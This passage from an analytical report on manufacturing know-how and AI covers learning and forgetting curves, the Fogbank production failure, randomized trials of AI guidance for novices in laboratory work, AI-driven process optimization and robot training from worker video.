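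The best rival explanation is that building two versions at once was inefficient. When Benkard added a fixed penalty for this to the ordinary learning curve, the fit improved greatly. The remaining squared error was 2.4, compared with 2.3 for the model with forgetting and incomplete carry-over. Overall fit barely distinguishes the two models, so the case for forgetting is that it explains when the hours changed, which a fixed penalty doesn't. Hours started to rise before the new version arrived. The new version then became steadily harder to build for about two years, although the number of versions stayed the same and output was increasing.

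The rate of forgetting is less certain. Earlier studies of wartime shipbuilding and service franchises had found much faster losses, with only 5 to 15% of experience remaining after a year. Those businesses and Lockheed all relied heavily on labour and had high turnover, so the rates may not apply to a chip plant, which improves mainly through changes to its settings. Benkard also couldn't tell how much of Lockheed's loss came from workers leaving or changing jobs, and how much from workers getting out of practice. Both are plausible, since turnover was high and a crew could spend four weeks on a single assembly and might not repeat a particular operation for a long time.

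Industry executives told Benkard that even changes meant to improve efficiency could set production back by upsetting workers' routines, so they preferred to leave a process alone, much as Intel did. Lockheed moved production of another aircraft, the P-3 patrol plane, to a different site in the middle of a run, with disastrous results, but a second move between two runs did little harm.

Forgetting would set back a fast build-out less than it did Lockheed, because much of the build-out's experience would be recent. If output doubled every year and the plants lost experience at Lockheed's rate, they would always have about 59% of the experience they would have had without forgetting. But this experience would still double every year, so forgetting would put them only about nine months behind. The greater danger is a pause. If a shortage of gears stopped the robot factories for a year and their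 workers moved to other jobs, the factories would restart well below their earlier productivity.

### A material that nobody could make any more

In 2000 the US government decided to resume production of a material code-named Fogbank, which it needed to refurbish the W76, a nuclear warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The agency in charge, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), was trying to recover a process that its own plants had run in the 1980s. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the agency had kept few records. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and the production plant was gone, leaving only a small pilot plant.

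NNSA recognised from the start that this was one of the programme's greatest risks. It planned to build the new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material, but it did little of this on time. The new plant opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over which safety rules applied. It was the first new manufacturing facility at the site in 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. Work in the pilot plant stopped after 2003 because other weapons programmes needed the money. When it resumed in 2004, staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected product quality.

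The agency had also set the substitute aside because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. Yet GAO noted that the agency's own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming it could do something again just because it had done it before.

In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches. It launched an emergency effort called Code Blue, which gave Fogbank priority at its laboratories and plants, but the first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, did not arrive until September 2008.

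Los Alamos National Laboratory published its own explanation in 2009, in an article that Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* identifies as "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". According to the summary in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new plant's product was purer than the original. The material needed the original level of impurity to work as intended, so NNSA changed the process to restore it and recertified production in 2008.

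Fogbank is probably the best real example of an unrecognised variable. The original plant had made good material for years, apparently without anyone knowing that an impurity was essential, and this didn't matter while production continued in the old way. The newcomers followed the old process in a modern plant and achieved higher purity, but lost the benefit of the impurity. The casting plant would have the same problem if it replaced the tap water in its release agent with purified water.

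Few records survived, so one of the original workers may have understood the impurity's importance but never written it down. An interview before that person retired could then have saved the knowledge. But the remaining experts and the people who wrote the surviving records had evidently not passed it on, and if the plant's staff had considered the impurity essential, they would have had good reason to put it in the specification.

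### How much of the delay came from lost know-how

GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. About $22 million went on solving the production problems, $23 million on a substitute and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby. Part of the standby money went on maintaining technicians' skills, so NNSA was paying to prevent a second loss of know-how. Estimates of the whole W76 programme's cost ranged from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion in the mid-2000s, so the overrun was at most about 3.3% of the total. The delay was more serious, because the navy had to replace ageing parts in its existing warheads while it waited.

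Bad management was at least partly to blame. GAO noted that the delay in opening the new plant almost exactly matched the programme's one-year delay. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read the audit as evidence that poor planning mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff. Nuclear Watch New Mexico argued that the agency had simply needed to give Fogbank some emphasis. Both groups opposed people who were using the episode to argue for new weapons or facilities, so they had a reason to play down the loss of expertise.

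The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published NNSA's answers to questions about the audit, in which the agency gave more weight to staffing. NNSA described the difficulties as normal for any new and technically complex production line, and said that retirements had made them worse. It had help from its other sites and from private industry, and considered the new Fogbank at least as good as the old.

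The two explanations are compatible. Poor management removed the spare time in the schedule, and the unknown requirement left staff with a hard problem to solve in the time that remained. A well-run programme would still have had to find the cause, but might have done so in the pilot plant around 2004 without delaying any warheads. The eight years from the decision to the recertification are therefore a poor measure of the time needed to recover the knowledge, because they include building a plant and a period when the pilot work had no funding.

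More complete records would probably have helped too. Teams at the Rocky Flats Plant, another American weapons site, now closed, documented every process in detail. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that it still uses those records to make better-informed decisions. But the laboratory also employs experienced people who can interpret them, so this doesn't show that a newcomer could restart production from the records alone.

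### What an AI would remember

The car plant's know-how would be the easiest for an AI to keep. Much of it was already in equipment and procedures, so the plant lost little when workers moved on. The AI's main advantage would be spreading improvements, such as the better clip, to similar plants.

Lockheed's know-how was mostly manual skill and organisational knowledge, held by people who kept leaving or changing jobs. An AI supervising them would remember every assembly that had gone wrong and what had fixed it, and could brief a newcomer before each four-week job. This might greatly reduce the loss if most of the wasted hours came from mistakes or tasks done in the wrong order. Newcomers would still need practice for work that depended on manual skill. A rapid build-out could lose this kind of skill quickly, because it would keep moving human workers to new jobs, as Lockheed's seniority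 rules did.

Robots would remove most of that problem, because a program that drives a rivet well today will still do so after a ten-year pause if the machine is in good condition. They would help less with a new model, where 30% of the experience was lost because the work had changed.

A plant run by an AI could also lose knowledge when the AI is replaced. Developers replace their models often, and a model that has learned to run a plant may hold some of that skill in a form that neither it nor its successor can write down. The owner could keep running the old model or have the new one train alongside it. Otherwise, the plant would depend on the old model's records, as NNSA depended on those of its former staff.

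Even with complete records, an AI might not be able to recover a process like Fogbank's, because sensors record only what somebody has chosen to measure. The casting plant's AI might log every dose of release agent for ten years and never analyse the water. If it kept samples of the water, the agent and the finished housings, it could later test them for things that had not been measured at the time, and would have a better chance of solving the problem. An unrecognised variable does no harm until somebody changes it, so the safest course would be to keep one small line running.

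## Trials of AI instructing inexperienced people in hands-on work

Even an AI with complete records of a process has to convey that knowledge to the people doing the work. The most direct test is to give beginners a physical task, let a randomly chosen half of them consult an AI, and compare the results. As in a new factory, the AI has a great deal of written knowledge but cannot do the physical work itself. Forethought's tenfold estimate for AI-directed labour depends heavily on how well such instruction works.

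### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete some basic laboratory work. Of the 153, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the latest AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

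All participants first had four hours of training in how to use AI. Nobody taught them the laboratory work or told them which materials to use, but they could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks, and very few did.

| Measure | AI and internet | Internet only |
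|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| What the organisers had assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What outside forecasters expected | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only nine people succeeded at the full set of tasks, so that result is nearly uninformative. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

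The results for single tasks are more useful. On the easiest core task, the AI group had a much higher success rate and finished about six days sooner. The difference in success narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants and reached it among regular attenders, though this was one positive result among several comparisons. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore probably helped a little, and is unlikely to have tripled the chance of success.

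The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, which suggests that AI helped people get started. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who never starts a task also misses all its later steps.

More than half of the internet-only group completed the easiest core task without a mentor or an AI, although experts had expected it to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Nobody in Collins's study built a laser from written sources alone, but those builders had no videos to watch and were making a newly invented device. Video may convey some skills that written instructions do not, at least for routine work that many people have filmed.

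The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity. Each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The blind judging makes it unlikely that the funders' interests affected the result, though AI developers might welcome a finding that their models give beginners little help with biology.

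### Bad advice as well as unskilled hands

Some participants were carrying out bad instructions, so the low success rates are weaker evidence of missing tacit knowledge than they appear. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task, which began with a choice of materials and method that participants could make entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people had requested the right materials and only 12 of them had succeeded, so a lack of manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle. However, many had also requested wrong materials and then used those, and only 29 had a plan that could have worked.

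The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore up to 41%, compared with 21% in the original analysis. If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The true number would probably be lower, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Good advice might have doubled the success rate, but more than half of the 60 would still have failed.

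According to Rodriguez and colleagues, AI models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. They think future trials could find a larger benefit. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet, so nobody knows how much the result has changed. One of the Active Site trial's senior authors, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Any trial this long will test models that are out of date by the time the results appear.

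An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory suggested a larger benefit. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*) gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a three-day task. Three of the five with AI completed it on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

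The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports more positive results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Beginners in its internal studies succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with AI help, and those who consulted the AI more were more likely to succeed. However, AISI gives no success rates for these studies, and the people who asked more questions may also have been more determined. In Active Site's trial, heavier users of AI were not significantly more successful at the easiest core task.

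AISI also found that AI raised non-experts' odds of writing a workable experimental plan 4.7-fold compared with using the internet alone, a much clearer benefit than anyone has measured in hands-on work. The difference seems to hold for experienced people too. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

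### Trials closer to manufacturing

*A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (Delphin, Soraruf and colleagues, November 2026) describes a trial of guided assembly by researchers at Fraunhofer Italia, an applied research institute. Eight participants put together and took apart a pneumatic piston, a metal cylinder that turns air pressure into movement. An overhead camera followed their hands and the parts, and software checked each step. The participants repeated the work with full, partial or no on-screen guidance.

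Delphin and colleagues found that people moved with fewer jerks and pauses when they had full guidance, but found no difference in how long the work took or how many steps failed. Eight people are too few to rule out a useful improvement in either. A piston with nine types of component may also be simple enough for most people to work out alone, leaving little for the guidance to improve.

Other researchers have tested AI advice on industrial decisions of the kind a supervisor might make from plant data. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared an AI chatbot with an ordinary graphical screen and found no detectable difference in overall accuracy. People worked faster with the chatbot on easy tasks, but this advantage shrank as tasks became more complex, and complex tasks are where a new plant would most need help.

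Headsets can show a worker where to act as well as what to do. *Guided Reality* (2025) describes a system that turns a user's question into a series of steps and displays visual guidance on the real objects. Sixteen people tried it, and four instructors discussed how they might use it in training. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) presents a similar adviser and measures of how well such systems work. This research shows that AI can now produce headset instructions without a human author. Finding out how much scrap and training time these instructions save a factory would take a much larger trial that compares them with ordinary training.

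*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) provides a rare comparison between beginners and experts. An AI wrote requests for physical help on behalf of a stuck robot, and people tried to carry them out. Beginners succeeded less often than experts in all four tasks, by 11 to 21 percentage points. In the hardest task, retrieving an object, 41% of beginners and 63% of experts succeeded. Beginners did somewhat better with the AI's requests than others had done with human-written requests, so the AI's requests were not unusually poor.

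A forecast that counts a former office worker as a full addition to the manual workforce assumes that AI closes the gap with experienced workers. The Active Site trial can't test that assumption because it compared beginners only with other beginners. In the retrieval task, beginners with AI instructions succeeded about two-thirds as often as experts with the same instructions. Recovering from a robot's failure differs from running a furnace, but the result is a reason to expect former office workers to contribute less than experienced workers at first.

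### Between a correct instruction and a correct result

Suppose the AI in the casting plant correctly tells a new worker, through an earpiece, to coat the hot mould with a thin, even film of release agent. The casting can still come out badly for several reasons, and live video would remove only some of them.

Even with a camera, the AI may not know what is in front of the worker. Before the Los Alamos pilot, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech, and it often told them to press a red button on machines that had none. Models have improved at interpreting images, and AISI found that in mid-2025 they began to outperform experts at diagnosing laboratory problems from pictures. Real work is still messier than most test images. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in November 2026, partly because tests that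 use images from published papers may miss the ambiguity of failed experiments.

Live video would probably solve most of this problem when the fault is in plain view. It would help less when a hand covers the part or the fault is inside a machine. Delphin and colleagues also found that shiny metal, which is common in factories, caused errors in their depth measurements.

A beginner may also be unable to describe the problem. The new sprayer might report that the casting stuck but not that the steam looked different, because he doesn't know that steam matters. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. Participants who uploaded more did not do significantly better on the easiest core task, so pictures alone may not have been enough. Live video would let the AI notice things nobody thought to report, such as the steam.

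People can also misunderstand the machine. In the robot study, beginners and experts differed most when they had to infer a connection that a request did not state. Experienced workers make such connections without noticing, and a headset that marks the exact part or control could supply some of them for a beginner.

Video is much less useful for teaching the feel of a task. Telling a worker to stop turning a bolt when it feels firm is useless if he has never felt a firm one. Factories often solve this with a tool such as a torque wrench, which clicks when the bolt is tight enough, so the worker doesn't have to judge the force. Other tools could be fitted with force sensors for the same purpose, but somebody has to design each one. Where no tool exists, the worker has to practise, and the AI can at best make the practice more efficient.

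Late feedback is often the hardest problem to fix. If an X-ray reveals holes in a pump housing two hours after the worker sprayed the mould, he may have repeated the mistake dozens of times and forgotten what he did differently on the good castings. Live video lets the AI correct mistakes immediately if it can recognise them as they happen. It doesn't shorten the wait for metal to cool or show hidden holes, but the AI could use a recording to compare how the worker made the good and bad castings.

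Following an AI's advice also takes attention. The Los Alamos volunteers found the video and voice version distracting and mostly went back to text. In the final trial, users complained that the AI's long answers slowed them down. The scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) wanted hands-free spoken help, with diagrams on a screen to refer back to, but some strongly disliked the idea of an AI interrupting them.

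Delphin and colleagues cite an old hypothesis from research on movement that constant feedback improves performance during practice but leaves people less able to do the task afterwards. They did not test whether their participants retained any skill.

Evidence from office work suggests that people can do a task better with an AI's help without learning to do it alone. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave some of 573 consultants ChatGPT and training in its use for unfamiliar data science tasks. Those with ChatGPT scored higher, though not as high as expert data scientists. When they later answered technical questions without it, there was no evidence that they did any better. The consulting firm BCG provided the participants, and OpenAI staff helped to design the tasks. Dependence on an AI might not matter much in a factory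 where the AI is always available, except for skills that it can't put into words and that workers have to acquire themselves.

### Applying the results to factories

The Active Site participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, about four working weeks, divided between several tasks. TSMC's American recruits trained for 12 to 18 months. A factory worker usually repeats a narrower job many more times, with colleagues nearby who can demonstrate it. An AI-run plant could also keep a few veterans to teach whatever the AI could not. These differences suggest that AI-guided factory workers would do better than the trial's participants, even without better models.

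In other ways the trial was easier than starting a factory. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did work that is already routine elsewhere. They could also fail repeatedly and still count as successful, whereas a production worker has to get the job right nearly every time because losses multiply from step to step.

The participants also worked alone, so the trials can't show whether AI can replace organisational know-how, such as the practice at the casting plant of ringing the furnace crew when shavings look odd. An AI that advised both crews might pass on that warning faster than they would, but it might also miss the shavings if no camera covered them.

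A trial in a real plant could settle much of this. An owner opening several similar production lines could randomly assign each line to train new workers with either AI or experienced instructors, then compare scrap and output every week for six months. Turning the AI off for a few days at the end would show how much the workers had learned.

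## AI systems that learn a process from experiments, sensors and recordings of workers

An AI can instruct a workforce well only if it knows how the process should run. It could learn this from people who have run a similar plant, or by running experiments, fitting sensors and filming skilled workers. The faster these methods work, the less a newcomer to the industry has to rely on know-how from experienced people.

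### Engineers against algorithms at Lam Research

Lam Research, an American maker of chip-making machines, ran an early test of whether a computer could develop a manufacturing process without inherited know-how. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers and algorithms competed in a simulator to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide with plasma, an electrically charged gas. A player chose a recipe (settings such as pressure, power, gas flows and temperature), and the simulator returned the hole's dimensions and a picture of its cross-section. The player kept trying until every measurement met the target. About three in 100,000 random recipes would succeed.

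Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, and each batch of recipes another $1,000, based on the real costs of wafers, measurement and machine time. The player with the lowest total cost won.

Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three seniors with more than seven years' experience each and three juniors with less than a year's. The seniors spent about half as much as the juniors to make the same progress, and the best senior reached the target for $105,000.

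The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. They started with 32 random recipes and no prior information about etching. Three algorithms made 100 attempts each, and only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the expert. Kanarik and colleagues let one attempt continue past the expert's total cost, and it eventually succeeded at $739,000. The rules put the algorithms at some disadvantage. They tested one recipe per batch, at $2,000 each, while an engineer who tested four at a time paid $1,250 per recipe. The algorithms also couldn't use the pictures. But the difference in price explains only a small part of the sevenfold gap in cost.

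The cheapest method was for the expert to start and an algorithm to finish. Kanarik and colleagues tested five points at which the expert could hand over to an algorithm. Handing over at the earliest point usually cost more than using the expert alone. Handing over at the third point had a median cost of $52,000 with the best algorithm, and later handovers cost more than that.

The expert did well at first because they knew roughly how each setting affects a plasma and could ignore most possible recipes. Near the target, the hole had to meet several requirements at once, and a change that corrected one measurement could spoil another. Engineers nearly always changed only one or two settings at a time, so they progressed slowly at this stage. The algorithms changed many settings together and by then had enough data to do it well.

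Much of the expert's early advantage would have been easy to write down. Along with the test results, the expert gave the algorithms a narrower range for each setting. Random guesses within those ranges would have beaten the expert's cost 13% of the time, compared with 11% for the best algorithm working alone, so simple limits helped at least as much as a sophisticated search method.

### Language models as process engineers

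Unlike the algorithms of 2023, language models have been trained on many textbooks about plasma. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested whether this general knowledge lets them tune an unfamiliar process. The process was atomic layer deposition, which builds a film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. Once a gas has saturated the surface, longer exposure adds nothing, so the aim is to find the shortest exposures that still saturate it.

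The agents, built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, had no previous data on the process. They reported success in nearly every run, usually after about 5 to 26 samples. But they sometimes stopped too early. When the process was slow and the first guess was much too short, the GPT-5 agent settled on exposures that gave only 86% of full growth on average. The task was much easier than Lam's because it had two settings instead of about ten.

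Lithography poses a harder problem. Light blurs the pattern it prints, so engineers distort the mask to compensate, following a recipe that can contain thousands of rules for particular shapes. A new rule can interfere with others, and engineers' lessons from earlier trials are scattered through code and logs. In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) built an agent that wrote notes after each trial and consulted them before the next. The notes recorded what had worked, under which conditions, and what might disprove the agent's explanation.

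Over ten trials on each of 20 simulated layouts, the agent cut the largest printing error from an average of 20.2 nanometres to 10.5. Bayesian optimisation reached 19.8, but it could adjust only settings that people had chosen in advance, while the agent could invent new rules. Other agents that could write rules are a fairer comparison, and they reached between 17.1 and 19.0. When Li and colleagues prevented the notes from changing, the final error on one of the chip's two layers was 8.1 nanometres instead of 5.4, but the change made little difference on the other layer.

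These notes record know-how that the agent produced for itself, and another copy could inherit it by reading them. In 2023 the computer needed an expert to guide it, but by 2026 a language model could often provide that guidance from general knowledge.

All of this work used simulators, which list the adjustable settings. In a real plant, the factor that matters may not be on the list, as with the impurity that Fogbank turned out to need. There still seems to be no good published evidence of language models tuning commercial chip, battery or materials plants.

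### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried the approach with real materials by connecting GPT-5 to a laboratory where robots mix and measure samples (Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). They aimed to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This technique produces proteins without living cells, in a mixture of cell contents and other ingredients that affect one another.

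GPT-5 chose the mixtures, the robots made them, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next set. In six rounds over six months, the system tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates, out of about 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates in the whole project. The cost of a gram of the test protein fell to $422, compared with $698 for the best earlier method.

People still did much of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' protocols, prepared the ingredients and loaded them. Early in the project, GPT-5 flagged large differences between the results of supposedly identical samples. Staff then tested the liquids by hand, diluted some so the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solid particles. Typical variation on a plate fell to 17%, from more than 40% on some early plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that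 such practical details still need experienced operators.

It is hard to say how much of the saving came from GPT-5's choices, because results improved sharply after several changes halfway through. Staff improved the cell extract and the DNA, and GPT-5 gained access to the internet and to the paper describing the previous record. But GPT-5 had suggested several of the paper's cheap ingredients before it had access to the paper, so it was not simply copying.

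The cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 on the plates that the robots used for most tests. Smith and colleagues think the difference is probably due to oxygen, which reaches the liquid more easily in the tubes. Moving from a laboratory to a factory vessel would be a much larger change, so an AI would have to repeat some experiments at each scale. It would also have to repeat some for each product, because when the team tried another of its best mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six formed in amounts large enough for a standard test to detect.

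A reaction usually took 20 hours, but each round took about a month. The last three rounds took two months in total. Much of the time was presumably spent preparing materials, waiting for machines and fixing problems, so better automation could have shortened the project considerably.

### When one experiment takes three months

Waiting is harder to avoid in chipmaking. Suppose a wafer takes three months to pass through a fab. An AI that waits for the finished chips before choosing its next change can run only four experiments in a row each year, however fast it analyzes the results. Developing a new process that needed 20 such rounds would take five years.

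Running batches of wafers in parallel can save a lot of time. The halving search that finds one cause among forty in at most six trials could take 18 months in a fab, because the trials run one after another. The AI could instead give each cause its own six-digit code of zeros and ones, with at least one 1 in each, and start six batches together. In the first batch it would correct every cause whose code has a 1 in first place, in the second every cause with a 1 in second place, and so on. Three months later, the real cause would be the one whose code has a 1 for every good batch and a 0 for every bad one.

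This works because six binary digits allow 64 codes, enough for forty causes. Like halving, it fails if causes interact or the real one isn't on the list. Parallel batches also take up machines that could be making chips for sale, and they can't be designed to answer questions that people think of only after seeing the results.

Large firms already do much of their development in parallel. According to Electronics360, Lam says its laboratories support more than a million experiments a year.

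A second way to save time is to run only part of the process. Gottscho, a senior Lam adviser, said in his talk *Big data, little data, and virtual twins* (2024) that one real etching recipe takes half a day. Examining a deep hole under an electron microscope adds 12 to 120 hours, and processing the images adds up to another day. A laboratory could therefore do roughly 55 to 350 such tests in a row each year, instead of four full rounds. Replacing 15 of the 20 rounds above with partial runs of a week each would cut development from five years to about a year and a half.

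But a partial run can miss interactions between distant steps. For example, a hole may look perfect after etching but have a shape that a later film can't fill. *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* describes batches of advanced chips passing through 1,000 to 2,000 closely linked steps, so such problems have many chances to arise.

If a sensor detects a problem a tenth of the way through a three-month run, the AI can respond after about nine days instead of waiting for the finished wafer. A single batch can generate hundreds of gigabytes of measurements, images and machine logs. Fabs used to keep only samples or summaries of these data. An AI could search the full record far more thoroughly than any team of engineers, but it would still miss a condition that no sensor measures, or a fault that appears only after the chip has been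 in use for months.

Simulation saves the most time. Gottscho compared real etching with Lam's simulator and with an emulator, a neural network that imitates the simulator:

| Way of testing a recipe | Time per recipe | Cost per recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Real etching | Half a day | $1,000 |
| Simulator | 8 minutes | $0.11 |
| Emulator | About a thousandth of a second | $0.0000003 |

The emulator learned from 240,533 simulated recipes, which would have taken more than three and a half years to run one after another. It can't be more accurate than the simulator, which includes only effects that somebody has modelled. Lam also already had calibration data, which a newcomer would first have to collect. A sensible AI would use simulation to discard poor recipes, then test the rest on real wafers.

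Three months is an extreme case. If the casting plant can cool and X-ray a housing within two hours, it can run twelve experiments in a row each day, and an AI could learn more in a week there than in several years at a fab. Waiting for experiments to finish would delay chips and long-lived parts much more than ordinary castings.

### Cameras on workers' heads

Experiments can find a good furnace setting, but robots also have to learn movements that people make without thinking. Companies are now recording these movements on a large scale. Hadid and Khandekar (2026) report in *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* that factory workers in India are being asked to wear cameras while they work.

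*HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's own recordings and two earlier collections, Egocentric-10K and Egocentric-100K. For *RoboCap-10k*, Hughes, Ali and colleagues (2026) used a six-camera hat to record employees in 11 countries during paid shifts.

| Dataset | Hours | Where people recorded it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric-10K | 10,000 | Factories | Video |
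| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | Manual jobs | Low-resolution video |
| HubEgo-100K, first release | 10,124 | Workplaces and homes | Video and head motion |
| RoboCap-10k | 10,000 | Workplaces | Video, head positions and estimated hand positions |

Ten thousand hours is about five years of one person's full-time work, so the largest collection covers about fifty years. The 12,227 people in HubEgo-100K typically recorded about 21 minutes each, and only 5.4% of the hours show manufacturing and assembly. The breadth of the recordings is useful because robots trained in many different places cope better with new ones. But 21 minutes of a veteran's work is unlikely to include rare tasks, such as diagnosing an unusual furnace fault that appears twice a year.

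Video also leaves out much of what a skilled worker uses. Hughes and colleagues did not record touch or force, and they note that their estimates of finger positions are least accurate when the fingers grip an object, because the object hides them. They recorded no sound either, so a robot could not learn from their data what a cutting tool sounds like as it wears out. They removed idle time, which may include the moments when a worker stops to think about a problem. The labels describe tasks and movements but don't show whether the product later passed inspection, so a robot that copied the sprayer in the casting plant could not tell from them when he had done the job well.

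An AI-run plant could fill some of these gaps itself by putting force sensors in the tools, keeping the audio and linking every recording to the X-ray of the finished part. It would need the workers' cooperation, and people who expect a robot to replace them have little reason to demonstrate their best techniques.

Developers have begun to train robot models on this kind of video. For example, *Zeva-Ego* (2026) used 4,439 hours from Egocentric-10K, which does not record exact hand movements. It is still unclear how much such training helps in a working factory, because the most detailed plant trials relied on demonstrations that people gave using the robots themselves.

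### Robots on working production lines

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Siemens to teach a pair of robot arms one packing job at its factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot had to take a transparent bag holding a cable and a manual from a pile and push it into a gap in a box, low enough for the lid to close. The team took a general-purpose robot model and trained it further on 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours in all, which people gave by remote control.

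The final success rate "did not meet expectations". In 65% of the failures, part of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, and in 23% the robot picked up several bags at once. Poor camera views caused many of the errors.

A person packing the box would shake the bag to settle its contents and curl it to fit the gap, but the robot learned neither movement. The operators found both hard to perform consistently by remote control, and the model had no memory to keep track of repeated shakes. Zhu and colleagues instead had one arm lift the bag so that gravity would settle the contents, while the other pressed it down.

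The Korean robot maker Neuromeka had much better results on its own electric-motor line, with far less data. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a robot inserted three flexible cables into each motor and soldered them, a job that skilled workers had done by hand. Each task needed less than 20 minutes of training data. In just over five hours, the robot finished 108 motors and succeeded in 322 of 324 cable operations. It took 159 seconds per motor, excluding safety pauses, compared with 141 for experienced workers.

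Neuromeka's robot had to learn much less, because conventional programs controlled the sequence and the predictable movements. It used learned skills only where the position of a part or the shape of a cable varied. Engineers also added a force sensor under the motor, because a jammed cable looked much the same on camera as one going in properly. The robot followed a simple rule in place of a worker's feel for a jam, pulling the cable back a few millimetres and trying again when the force rose too high.

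The gap around each cable was only 0.3 to 0.6 mm. The method that produced RoboCap-10k's hand positions was off by about 9 mm on average in tests, so recordings like those could have shown the robot roughly what to do, but not the precise movements needed to get the cable into the hole.

Neuromeka's employees ran the trial themselves in a factory they knew well, and it lasted five hours, which is short for a production line. A longer test would be useful, because *Habilis-β* (2026) found that robot models with a high success rate on a single attempt can perform much worse when they repeat a task. A slightly misplaced part at the end of one cycle makes the next cycle harder.

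Chinese manufacturers are trying robots in more plants, though most of the results come from the companies that sell them. According to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), the robot maker Aitu reports a 97% success rate at separating pieces of one type of fabric. Another company's robot reportedly completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics plant without an error. Aitu's general manager said its robots could do individual jobs well but could not run a whole production flow without people. Yicai's *速度不及人工、成本高于机械臂，3C代工厂为何重押人形机器人？* (2026) describes humanoids in electronics plants as slower than people and more expensive than ordinary robot arms.

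Robots already at work can also learn from their mistakes. When an early version of Neuromeka's system failed, engineers demonstrated the right movement from the point of failure. These corrections totaled less than a minute of extra data for cable insertion and soldering combined, and an AI could copy that data to every similar line.
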